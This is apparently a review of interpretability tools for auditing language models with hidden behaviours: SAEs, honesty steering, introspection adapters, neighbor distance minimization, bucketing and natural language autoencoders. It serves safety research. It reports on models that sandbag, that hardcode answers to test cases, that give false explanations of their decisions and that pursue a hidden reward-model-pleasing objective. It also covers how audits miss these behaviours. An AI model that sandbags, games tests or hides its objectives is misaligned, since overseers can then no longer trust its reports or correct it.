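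In another case, the model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases. The SAE showed relevant features, for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. A better agent might have found the cheating from the same features, so the low success rate partly reflects the limits of Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent.

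The results also depend on how the models learned their behaviour. Text completion succeeded 87% of the time on models trained on documents and then given ordinary fine-tuning not to confess, probably because continuing a text resembles their training. For models trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The average over all 56 models therefore does not predict how well a tool will work on a model with an unknown history.

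Some audits may fail because the model doesn't reliably show the behaviour it was trained to have. *AuditBench* also includes smaller versions based on Qwen3-14B, and *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of them for use as tests. Only seven passed, by showing their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises the wider doubt that tools which find implanted behaviours may not find those that arise naturally.

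### Honesty as a substitute for the unknown concept

Steering towards honesty made results worse in *AuditBench* because the steered models often admitted to problems they did not have. A later study, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), also steered towards honesty, but used a new dataset and applied the direction differently. On the models trained on documents, the agent's success rate rose from 42–44% without steering to 83–91% with it.

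These were the easier models, and text completion had done about as well on them. Even so, the result qualifies the missing-hypothesis argument. The researchers needed labels for honesty but not for flattery, Russia or AI regulation. A direction for one general, known concept made the models reveal specific behaviours that the auditor had not named. This can work only if the model can describe its behaviour, and the model in the refund example might be unable to describe its trigger.

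In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) train models to give such descriptions. They fine-tune hundreds of copies of a model to have known behaviours, then train one LoRA adapter that makes each copy report its own. Attaching the adapter to a model with an unfamiliar behaviour should make that model report it too. With the adapter, the auditing agent had a 59% success rate on *AuditBench*, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison. The lead may be smaller, since text completion reaches 58% in the latest *AuditBench* figures. *WaXup* (2026) has since improved the adapters by reducing overfitting in their training.

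The replicated hidden-objective model was harder. Over 100 questions, it admitted to 16 of its 52 biases with the adapter and two without it. It never said that it was trying to please reward models. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which adds an honest persona that reviews the model's answers, detected with 96% accuracy when the auditing-game model was exploiting a bias, and could identify the bias. Neither method has been shown to recover the reason for the biases as well as it recovers the biases themselves, so an auditor would still have to infer the common objective.

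An auditor can know what problem to look for and still fail to find it. In a second blind auditing game, one team trained models to sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests of ability, and another team tried to identify them. Shenoy and colleagues report that none of the second team's ten detection methods reliably identified the sandbagging models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* suggests that this may be because a model can sandbag without representing itself as doing so deliberately. Such a model may contain no concept of sandbagging for an auditor to find.

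### When the model gives a false reason

If a model can accurately describe its own behavior, an auditing tool may seem to reveal the model's inner workings even though it has only prompted a better answer. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder. To control for it, they trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions from ten named facts, with each copy following a hidden rule that used one to four of these facts. A third of the copies also learned to give a correct explanation of their rule, a third learned to give a false one, and a third learned no explanation.

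In one illustration, a model decides whether to violate a safety policy. The true rule behind its decision depends on the level of oversight, whether logging is on, and the risk, but its explanation refers to the user's authorisation, the user's trust score, and the complexity of the request.

An auditing agent saw ten decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict other decisions by the same model. Let D be the ten examples, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, and Y the decision on a new input X. Zhong and colleagues prove that for an ideal predictor

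gain in accuracy from W ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The term I measures how much W reveals about the decision to someone who has everything else. If a truthful explanation already reveals the rule, I is zero and no tool can help.

When the model's explanations were truthful, asking it worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were false or absent, methods based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the decision is to each fact, improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. SAEs gave no reliable benefit. Their features mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt, not which ones the model used.

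The task was also much easier than finding a hidden objective, because the auditor had a list of ten candidates that was guaranteed to contain the right ones. However, the SAEs came from the original Gemma, so they may have had no feature for a rule that the model learned later.

### Discovering concepts or acting on them

SAEs did worse than supervised methods on most benchmarks that specified the concept in advance. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) argues that these benchmarks are the wrong test of SAEs. To detect a known concept or steer towards it, a researcher can use a probe, a prompt or fine-tuning. Unlike these methods, an SAE produces a list of candidate concepts when nobody knows what to look for.

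Part of their argument is that an inaccurate feature can still be useful. A feature for dogs that misses half of the texts about dogs is a poor detector, but it can still lead researchers to suspect that dogs matter in some dataset, which they can then check directly without the SAE.

One of their main examples is a search for what makes people click on news headlines. Researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those from topic models or direct prompting, and human raters found them more helpful. The same five people wrote that study and the position paper, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

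The other main example comes from Anthropic's work with transcoders, a close relative of SAEs. A language model had written a line ending in "grab it" and was about to write a rhyming one. Features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active before the second line began. This suggested that the model had chosen its rhyme in advance, and interventions confirmed it. A researcher could have tested that hypothesis with DAS, but only after thinking of it.

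The distinction between known and unknown concepts explains much of the evidence, but not all of it. Finding an accidental cue in a dataset is a discovery task, yet Kantamneni and colleagues matched SAEs at it with simple baselines. SAEs also helped little with discovery in *AuditBench*. Conversely, Jørgensen and Hansen found SAE features that steered well towards some known topics.

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, the 2026 version of the paper, drops the original title's advice not to use SAEs to act on known concepts. Its abstract says only that SAEs may be less effective for this. The claim that SAEs are useful for discovering unknowns is better supported, provided it means that SAEs can suggest good hypotheses, not that they do so better than every other method.

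### A known cue without labelled data

Marks thinks most of the expected value of interpretability comes from cases where no data isolates a known concept, but attributes only about 35% of the total to discovering unexpected problems.

One of Marks's examples is a classifier that learns to recognise professions from biographies in which profession and gender are correlated. Anyone might suspect that it relies on gender, but removing this cue is difficult without biographies that separate the two. Marks and his colleagues removed it by switching off the SAE features that concerned gender. He acknowledges that simply deleting certain words later proved to work well too, which makes the task a weaker demonstration than it first seemed.

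A harder example is a model that might report either what it believes or what it expects a person to believe. The two reports agree whenever the person is right. If people cannot tell when they are wrong, they cannot label the cases that would separate the two mechanisms. A researcher can name both variables and still be unable to train DAS on them.

Neither use requires a complete dictionary. Some researchers had hoped for one, because an auditor could then read through every feature and be sure that nothing dangerous had been left out. Marks accepts that SAEs fall well short of this. He treats them as a way to cluster activations that is only loosely connected to the model's mechanisms, but thinks even a rough description can be useful.

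### Whether the search needs a dictionary

Every successful audit needed some way to produce candidate objectives or behaviours that the auditor had not thought of. The human audit does not show that this requires a dictionary, because the team that failed lacked the weights and training data as well as an SAE. In *AuditBench*, agents found more hidden behaviours with generated prompts than with SAE features.

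Searching the training data for a hidden objective is not always possible. Shenoy and colleagues trained nine models to answer harmful requests written in a cipher, using only harmless or encrypted data, so someone reading the data might find nothing wrong. Their adapter still led to the correct conclusion at least once for seven of the nine models, again without a dictionary.

An SAE can show only what its features capture, and how well an adapter works may depend on how closely a new behaviour resembles those it was trained on. An auditor who does not know how a model acquired its objective therefore has good reason to use several methods, possibly including an SAE.

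Any candidate they produce still needs a causal test, and DAS could provide one. A permanent objective poses an extra problem because it has the same value on every input, so swapping it between inputs changes nothing. For the reward-model case, one could vary what the prompt says about reward models. The base prompt could say that they dislike answers with a proverb, and the source prompt that they like them. If the model is trying to please reward models, swapping in the source's value for this variable should make it add a proverb. A subspace that also worked for chocolate, films and preferences left out of its training would be much stronger evidence of a common objective than 52 separate rules would be.

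## Finding subspaces and variables without a prior hypothesis

DAS can only test a candidate variable that the auditor already has. Two recent methods try to help find candidates while still working with subspaces. Neighbor distance minimization divides the whole activation space into subspaces without using labels. Bucketing starts from a hypothesis that works only some of the time and uses the failed swaps to find the variable missing from that hypothesis.

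### Values that exclude one another

In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Xinting Huang and Michael Hahn (2025) observe that many features cannot occur together. For example, the previous token cannot be both "the" and "of", and the subject of a sentence cannot be both Alice and Bob. A network can pack such features into a few dimensions without interference, because they are never active at the same time. Features that often occur together need directions that are closer to perpendicular. Huang and Hahn therefore expect each group of mutually exclusive features to have its own subspace, perpendicular to the others. Each subspace would then correspond to a variable, and the features in it to the variable's possible values.

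One could find such subspaces without labels by looking for axes along which activations lie close to their nearest neighbours. Suppose a network stores the colour of a shape in one coordinate (1 for red, −1 for blue) and its size in another (1 for large, −1 for small). The four kinds of shape have the activations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Along either axis, every point coincides with another one, so the distance to its nearest neighbour is 0. If we turn the axes by 45°, the coordinates along each new axis are √2, 0, 0 and −√2. Two of the four points are now 1.41 from their nearest neighbour, and the average distance rises from 0 to 0.71 because each new axis mixes colour and size.

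Neighbor distance minimization (NDM) searches for the rotation that brings neighbours closest together. It multiplies N activations by an orthogonal matrix R, divides the new coordinates into S blocks, and minimises

(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ ‖(Rhₙ)ₛ − (Rhₙ*)ₛ‖

Here (Rhₙ)ₛ is the part of activation n that lies in block s, and n* is the activation whose part in that block is nearest to it. An activation can have a different nearest neighbour in each block.

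Huang and Hahn also justify the objective in terms of entropy H, a measure of how unpredictable a quantity is. The total correlation of the blocks, which measures how much they depend on one another, is

C = H(X₁) + … + H(X_S) − H(X₁, …, X_S)

A rotation does not change the last term. Points that lie closer together generally have lower entropy, so shrinking the distances within each block should make the blocks more independent. The argument is loose because the standard entropy estimate uses the logarithm of the distance, but it does not require features to fall into exclusive groups.

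NDM also determines the number and size of the blocks during training. It starts with many small blocks of equal size and regularly estimates the mutual information between each pair, which is how much one block reveals about the other. It divides this by the pair's total number of dimensions, merges pairs whose result exceeds a threshold, and continues to train R. Training stops when no pair's result exceeds the threshold.

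Huang and Hahn first tried NDM on a small network that compresses 40 features into 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20, and each group had one active feature in 75% of examples and none in the rest. The network learned to put the two groups in perpendicular subspaces. NDM used only the activations, starting with six two-dimensional blocks and ending with two six-dimensional blocks, each of which depended almost entirely on one group. In networks with up to 400 features, the result was close to the true division but not perfect, because training sometimes got stuck with a block that mixed two groups.

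### GPT-2 and two larger models

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Huang and Hahn used two tasks that earlier researchers had traced through GPT-2 small. One was indirect object identification (IOI). In the other, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Huang and Hahn swapped one subspace at a time between inputs that differed in a known variable, such as the position of the repeated name. If a single subspace holds the variable, only one swap should have a large effect.

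They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. For the effects Δ₁ to Δ_S of the S swaps,

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Δᵢ − Δⱼ| / (2S Σᵢ Δᵢ)

G is 0 if every swap has the same effect and close to 1 if only one swap has an effect. In the year task, for example, swapping one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the probability of a valid year by 29.7 percentage points, and no other swap lowered it by more than 5.4. A partition could get a high G by putting almost everything into one large subspace. To guard against this, Huang and Hahn also calculated G after dividing each effect by the subspace's number of dimensions, and again after dividing by its variance. The table gives averages over all three versions and five tests.

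| Partition | Average concentration |
|---|---|
| NDM | 0.71 |
| Subspaces from clusters of SAE features | 0.56 |
| Principal components | 0.38 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |

The first two scores are probably somewhat optimistic because each is the best result from several settings. Scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 across 24 settings for NDM, and from 0.31 to 0.56 across 13 settings for the SAE clusters. NDM was also not ahead on every test, since the raw effect for the identity of the repeated name was more concentrated in the SAE clusters (0.74 against 0.50).

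To interpret a subspace, Huang and Hahn looked for other texts that produced nearly the same activation within it. In layer 4, NDM divided the 768 dimensions into 11 subspaces. One encoded the current token, another encoded the previous token, and others encoded the position in the text, the topic, or whether a token had appeared before. Huang and Hahn could not interpret two of these 11 subspaces, or four of the 13 in layer 9.

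A subspace that nobody can interpret may still be important. In one of the puzzling subspaces, almost all activations pointed in a similar direction. Layer 8 had a subspace of the same kind, and swapping it affected the position of the repeated name more than swapping any other subspace did. An auditor who ignored it because they couldn't label it would have missed the variable being tested.

The last experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, for which no detailed account of the mechanism existed. One prompt contained a false statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, followed by an unfinished sentence about Planck's prize. The model could repeat "Literature" from the context or answer "Physics" from stored knowledge. Huang and Hahn made two altered versions of each prompt. In one, they replaced both mentions of Planck with an invented name, so the model had no stored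 knowledge about the person. In the other, they replaced only the first mention, so the context no longer gave Planck's prize.

Qwen normally gave the context's answer about 60% of the time. Swapping in one 256-dimensional subspace from the prompts with two invented names raised this to 100%. Swapping in the same subspace from the prompts with one invented name left the rate of stored answers unchanged, so the subspace seems to matter only for stored knowledge. A separate 64-dimensional subspace mattered only for the context. Gemma showed a similar separation. Random rotations and principal components usually gave subspaces that affected both kinds of answer. The subspaces might carry something that helps the model retrieve knowledge, such as a signal that a name has been repeated, so Huang and Hahn don't claim that they encode the knowledge itself.

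### A partition of the whole space

NDM needs no proposed variable, but it gives up an advantage of DAS, which can identify one subspace without specifying how the rest of the activation is divided. NDM has to divide all the dimensions at once, so it returns to a global decomposition, made of subspaces instead of directions. The result is basis-free within each subspace, because rotating the axes there changes none of the distances, but it still depends on how the dimensions are divided among subspaces.

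Those boundaries depend on the settings, much as SAE features depend on the size of the dictionary. In layer 9 of GPT-2, the 24 settings produced between 5 and 19 subspaces. The two best settings both averaged 0.71, one with 13 subspaces in that layer and the other with 15. Collecting the activations from a different body of text lowered the best average to 0.61. There is little reason to treat any one of these partitions as the model's own, but a researcher could try several and keep a subspace that passes a causal test.

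The method can also miss what an auditor wants to find. In GPT-2, the blocks start with 32 dimensions and can only grow, so a variable that needs one or two dimensions will share its subspace with something else. Strongly related variables also end up in the same subspace. Huang and Hahn did not try to separate a city's country from its continent, as RAVEL requires, because they expected the model to store the two together, and expected NDM to merge them even if the model stored them separately. A rare trigger phrase would probably be hard to find too, since it would contribute almost nothing to the average distance.

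In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) keep the dictionary but make each entry a small subspace. They argue that an ordinary SAE splits a concept such as the month because it assigns a single direction to each feature. Suppose the months lie on a circle of radius 1 and the SAE can use only one direction at a time. The SAE then needs 16 directions for every point on the circle to be within 0.1 of a line along one of them, and 158 for every point to be within 0.01. If it can use two directions together, two are enough.

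Their autoencoder has K groups of r directions each. For group k, it computes

aₖ = Eₖh

and keeps only the groups for which ‖aₖ‖ is largest. It then reconstructs the activation as the sum of Dₖaₖ over those groups. An extra term in the loss, λ Σₖ ‖DₖEₖ‖_* (the sum of each matrix's singular values), discourages groups from using more dimensions than they need.

On GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi used 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active at a time. They tested ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, colours and animals. A linear classifier using a single group correctly identified which member of a family the text mentioned 86.2% of the time, compared with 68.9% using up to six features from the best ordinary SAE. Absorption, in which other features represent part of a concept in place of its main features, averaged 23.9% across these families with the groups and 46.4% with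 the best ordinary SAE.

The groups reconstructed activations slightly less well, and short written descriptions predicted their activity less accurately (83.2%, compared with 86.3 to 88.4% for ordinary features). A group does not always correspond to one concept; one responded to days, months, years and seasons. But the groups can influence the model's output. In Mistral-7B, removing an activation's component in the subspace for months lowered the average probability of a month name from 86.1% to 40.9%. Unlike NDM, this method does not require perpendicular subspaces, so it can fit thousands of them into 768 dimensions. The method still produces a global dictionary, and someone has to choose its size and label its entries.

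### Learning from failed swaps

Bucketing looks for structure in the results of swaps instead of in the activations. Pîslar and colleagues had already grouped inputs according to which algorithm fitted them, but their procedure could not explain why an input belonged to its group. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, use the groups to improve the hypothesis. Their method has four steps:

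1. Keep only inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Use DAS or another method to find a part of the activation that partly fits the hypothesis.
3. Test every pair of inputs in both directions, and link two inputs if both swaps give the predicted answer. Then look for groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked.
4. Train a classifier to predict the group of a new input, and examine which properties it uses.

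They first applied it to GPT-2 small, trained to judge strings of six tokens, t₀ to t₅. The answer depends on three conditions:

o₁: t₂ and t₄ differ  
o₂: t₀ and t₅ differ  
o₃: t₁ and t₃ are the same

The right answer is "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃". The formula "(o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃)" always gives the same answer, so the model's 99.7% accuracy did not show which formula it computed.

Li and colleagues began with a hypothesis whose only variable was the final answer. Using DAS, they found a near-perfect match at the end of the prompt and a partial one at an earlier token, where the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was about 0.78. When they linked the inputs, they found one group in which o₁ and o₂ were never both true and another in which they always were. Swaps usually worked within each group but often failed between them.

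This is what we would expect if the direction at the earlier token stored only o₃. Consider two inputs:

| Input | o₁ and o₂ | o₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | False | False | False |
| B | True | False | True |

Under the hypothesis, copying the direction from B into A should give B's answer, "true". But o₃ is false in both, so the swap changes nothing and the model still outputs "false". The answer must also depend on whether o₁ and o₂ are both true, which is how A and B differ.

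The score also fits this explanation. If the three conditions are independent and each is true half the time, swapping o₃ gives the predicted answer whenever the source's o₃ is true. When it is false, the swap works only if the conjunction has the same value in both inputs, which happens 5/8 of the time. The expected IIA is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 × 5/8, or about 0.81.

Li and colleagues then added the conjunction to the hypothesis as a variable. DAS located it almost perfectly at one token and partially at an earlier one. Grouping inputs by swaps at the earlier token separated out those where o₁ was false, so they added o₁ as a variable too. They concluded that the model uses the first formula and not the second.

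The researchers described the groups in terms of o₁, o₂ and o₃, which they had defined when creating the task, so an auditor would have more to discover than they did. A second classifier used SAE features instead and mostly agreed with the first, so hand-made labels are not strictly necessary. But the links show only which inputs belong together, and someone still has to recognise what those inputs have in common.

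### Partial hypotheses in larger models

The second task gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", then asked who had filled a particular container. The hypothesis was that the model uses the position of the right statement to find the answer. Li and colleagues swapped the whole activation at the last token between pairs of prompts from a set of 512. Testing every pair in both directions takes about 262,000 swaps.

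Only 24% of the pairs were linked. The hypothesis worked when the question concerned one of the first three statements or the last one, and mostly failed for the six in between, a pattern earlier researchers had found by comparing positions one at a time. The IIA was 90% among prompts that a classifier selected by position alone and 98% among those it selected using SAE features, so something besides position also seems to matter. The SAE helped describe where the hypothesis holds but had no role in finding the groups.

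The third task used multi-task DAS on RAVEL data to find a subspace for a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B. The IIA was only 14.3%, but bucketing found one group of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. Li and colleagues concluded that the subspace separates a few major languages and does not represent language in general.

Even that conclusion may be too strong. A swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English", so a subspace that had no effect on the answer would pass the test. The overall score could also come mostly from pairs of cities that share a language. The same problem affects the logic task's second group, where the answer is always "true". In that task, the evidence came from the failures between the groups. A high score within a group is informative only if some of its swaps should change the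 answer.

Bucketing can help supply a missing hypothesis. It requires a task with known answers, but it can start from the answer itself, without a named intermediate variable. In the refund example, the first hypothesis had a single variable, whether the customer had returned the item in time. Messages with the phrase "as we discussed" would fail every swap with an ordinary late return as the source, so they would end up outside the main group. An auditor could then read them and notice the phrase, but only if the sample contained such messages. Li and colleagues also note that they mostly tested single-variable hypotheses, and that large groups may be hard to find when several variables interact.

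### Descriptions in plain language

Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, assume even less in advance. In the version by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a model called the verbalizer writes the descriptions, and a second model reconstructs the activations from them. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a more accurate reconstruction. Before this, both models train on summaries of the text that produced each activation. Without that earlier training, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

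Nobody has to ask a question to get these descriptions of activations, whereas users of the models in *Activation Oracles* (2025) have to think of one. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activations showed that it treated the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied, and before the prompt gave any plausible reason to do so. This led the auditors to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses, and it is hard to see what question would have led them there.

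The descriptions also helped with the model that had a hidden objective of pleasing reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an autoencoder and an SAE on general text, without the documents that described the biases. With the autoencoder, auditing agents could find the hidden objective even without access to the training data. The SAE did not reliably help. However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, so it may already have contained information about the biases. The autoencoder also did not help agents find noticeably more of the individual behaviours, and the descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a later layer did not mention reward models.

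Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can be good enough to reconstruct an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. There is some evidence for this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often contained false claims about the text, and that this did not improve with training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were also more reliable.

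In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that descriptions can become less useful even as reconstruction improves. On Qwen3-8B, scores on all their tests improved over the first 100 training steps. By step 500, the descriptions had become worse at revealing when a book was written and how the model solved a mathematics problem, although the reconstructions were still improving. Rewarding true claims during a short final phase made the descriptions considerably more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague.

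Even so, the descriptions contained information that the model could not readily report. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen identified a book's period, an essay writer's native language and a blog author's age more accurately from descriptions of a few activations than from the text itself. The benefit may be smaller for stronger models, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone.

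Knowing what an activation contains may not reveal what causes a behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* tested this on natural mistakes. Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters a and b. Another model had to predict whether such an edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or SAEs than with the transcript alone. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

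The tools in that comparison could only read activations, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed one way to turn a description into an intervention. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number after telling it in the system prompt that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, reconstructed the activation from both versions, and added a multiple of the difference between the reconstructions to the original activation. This made the model much more likely to give an odd number, while adding a random vector had a weaker effect. In a similar experiment on rhymes, they tried to replace the planned word "rabbit" with "mouse", which worked only about half the time.
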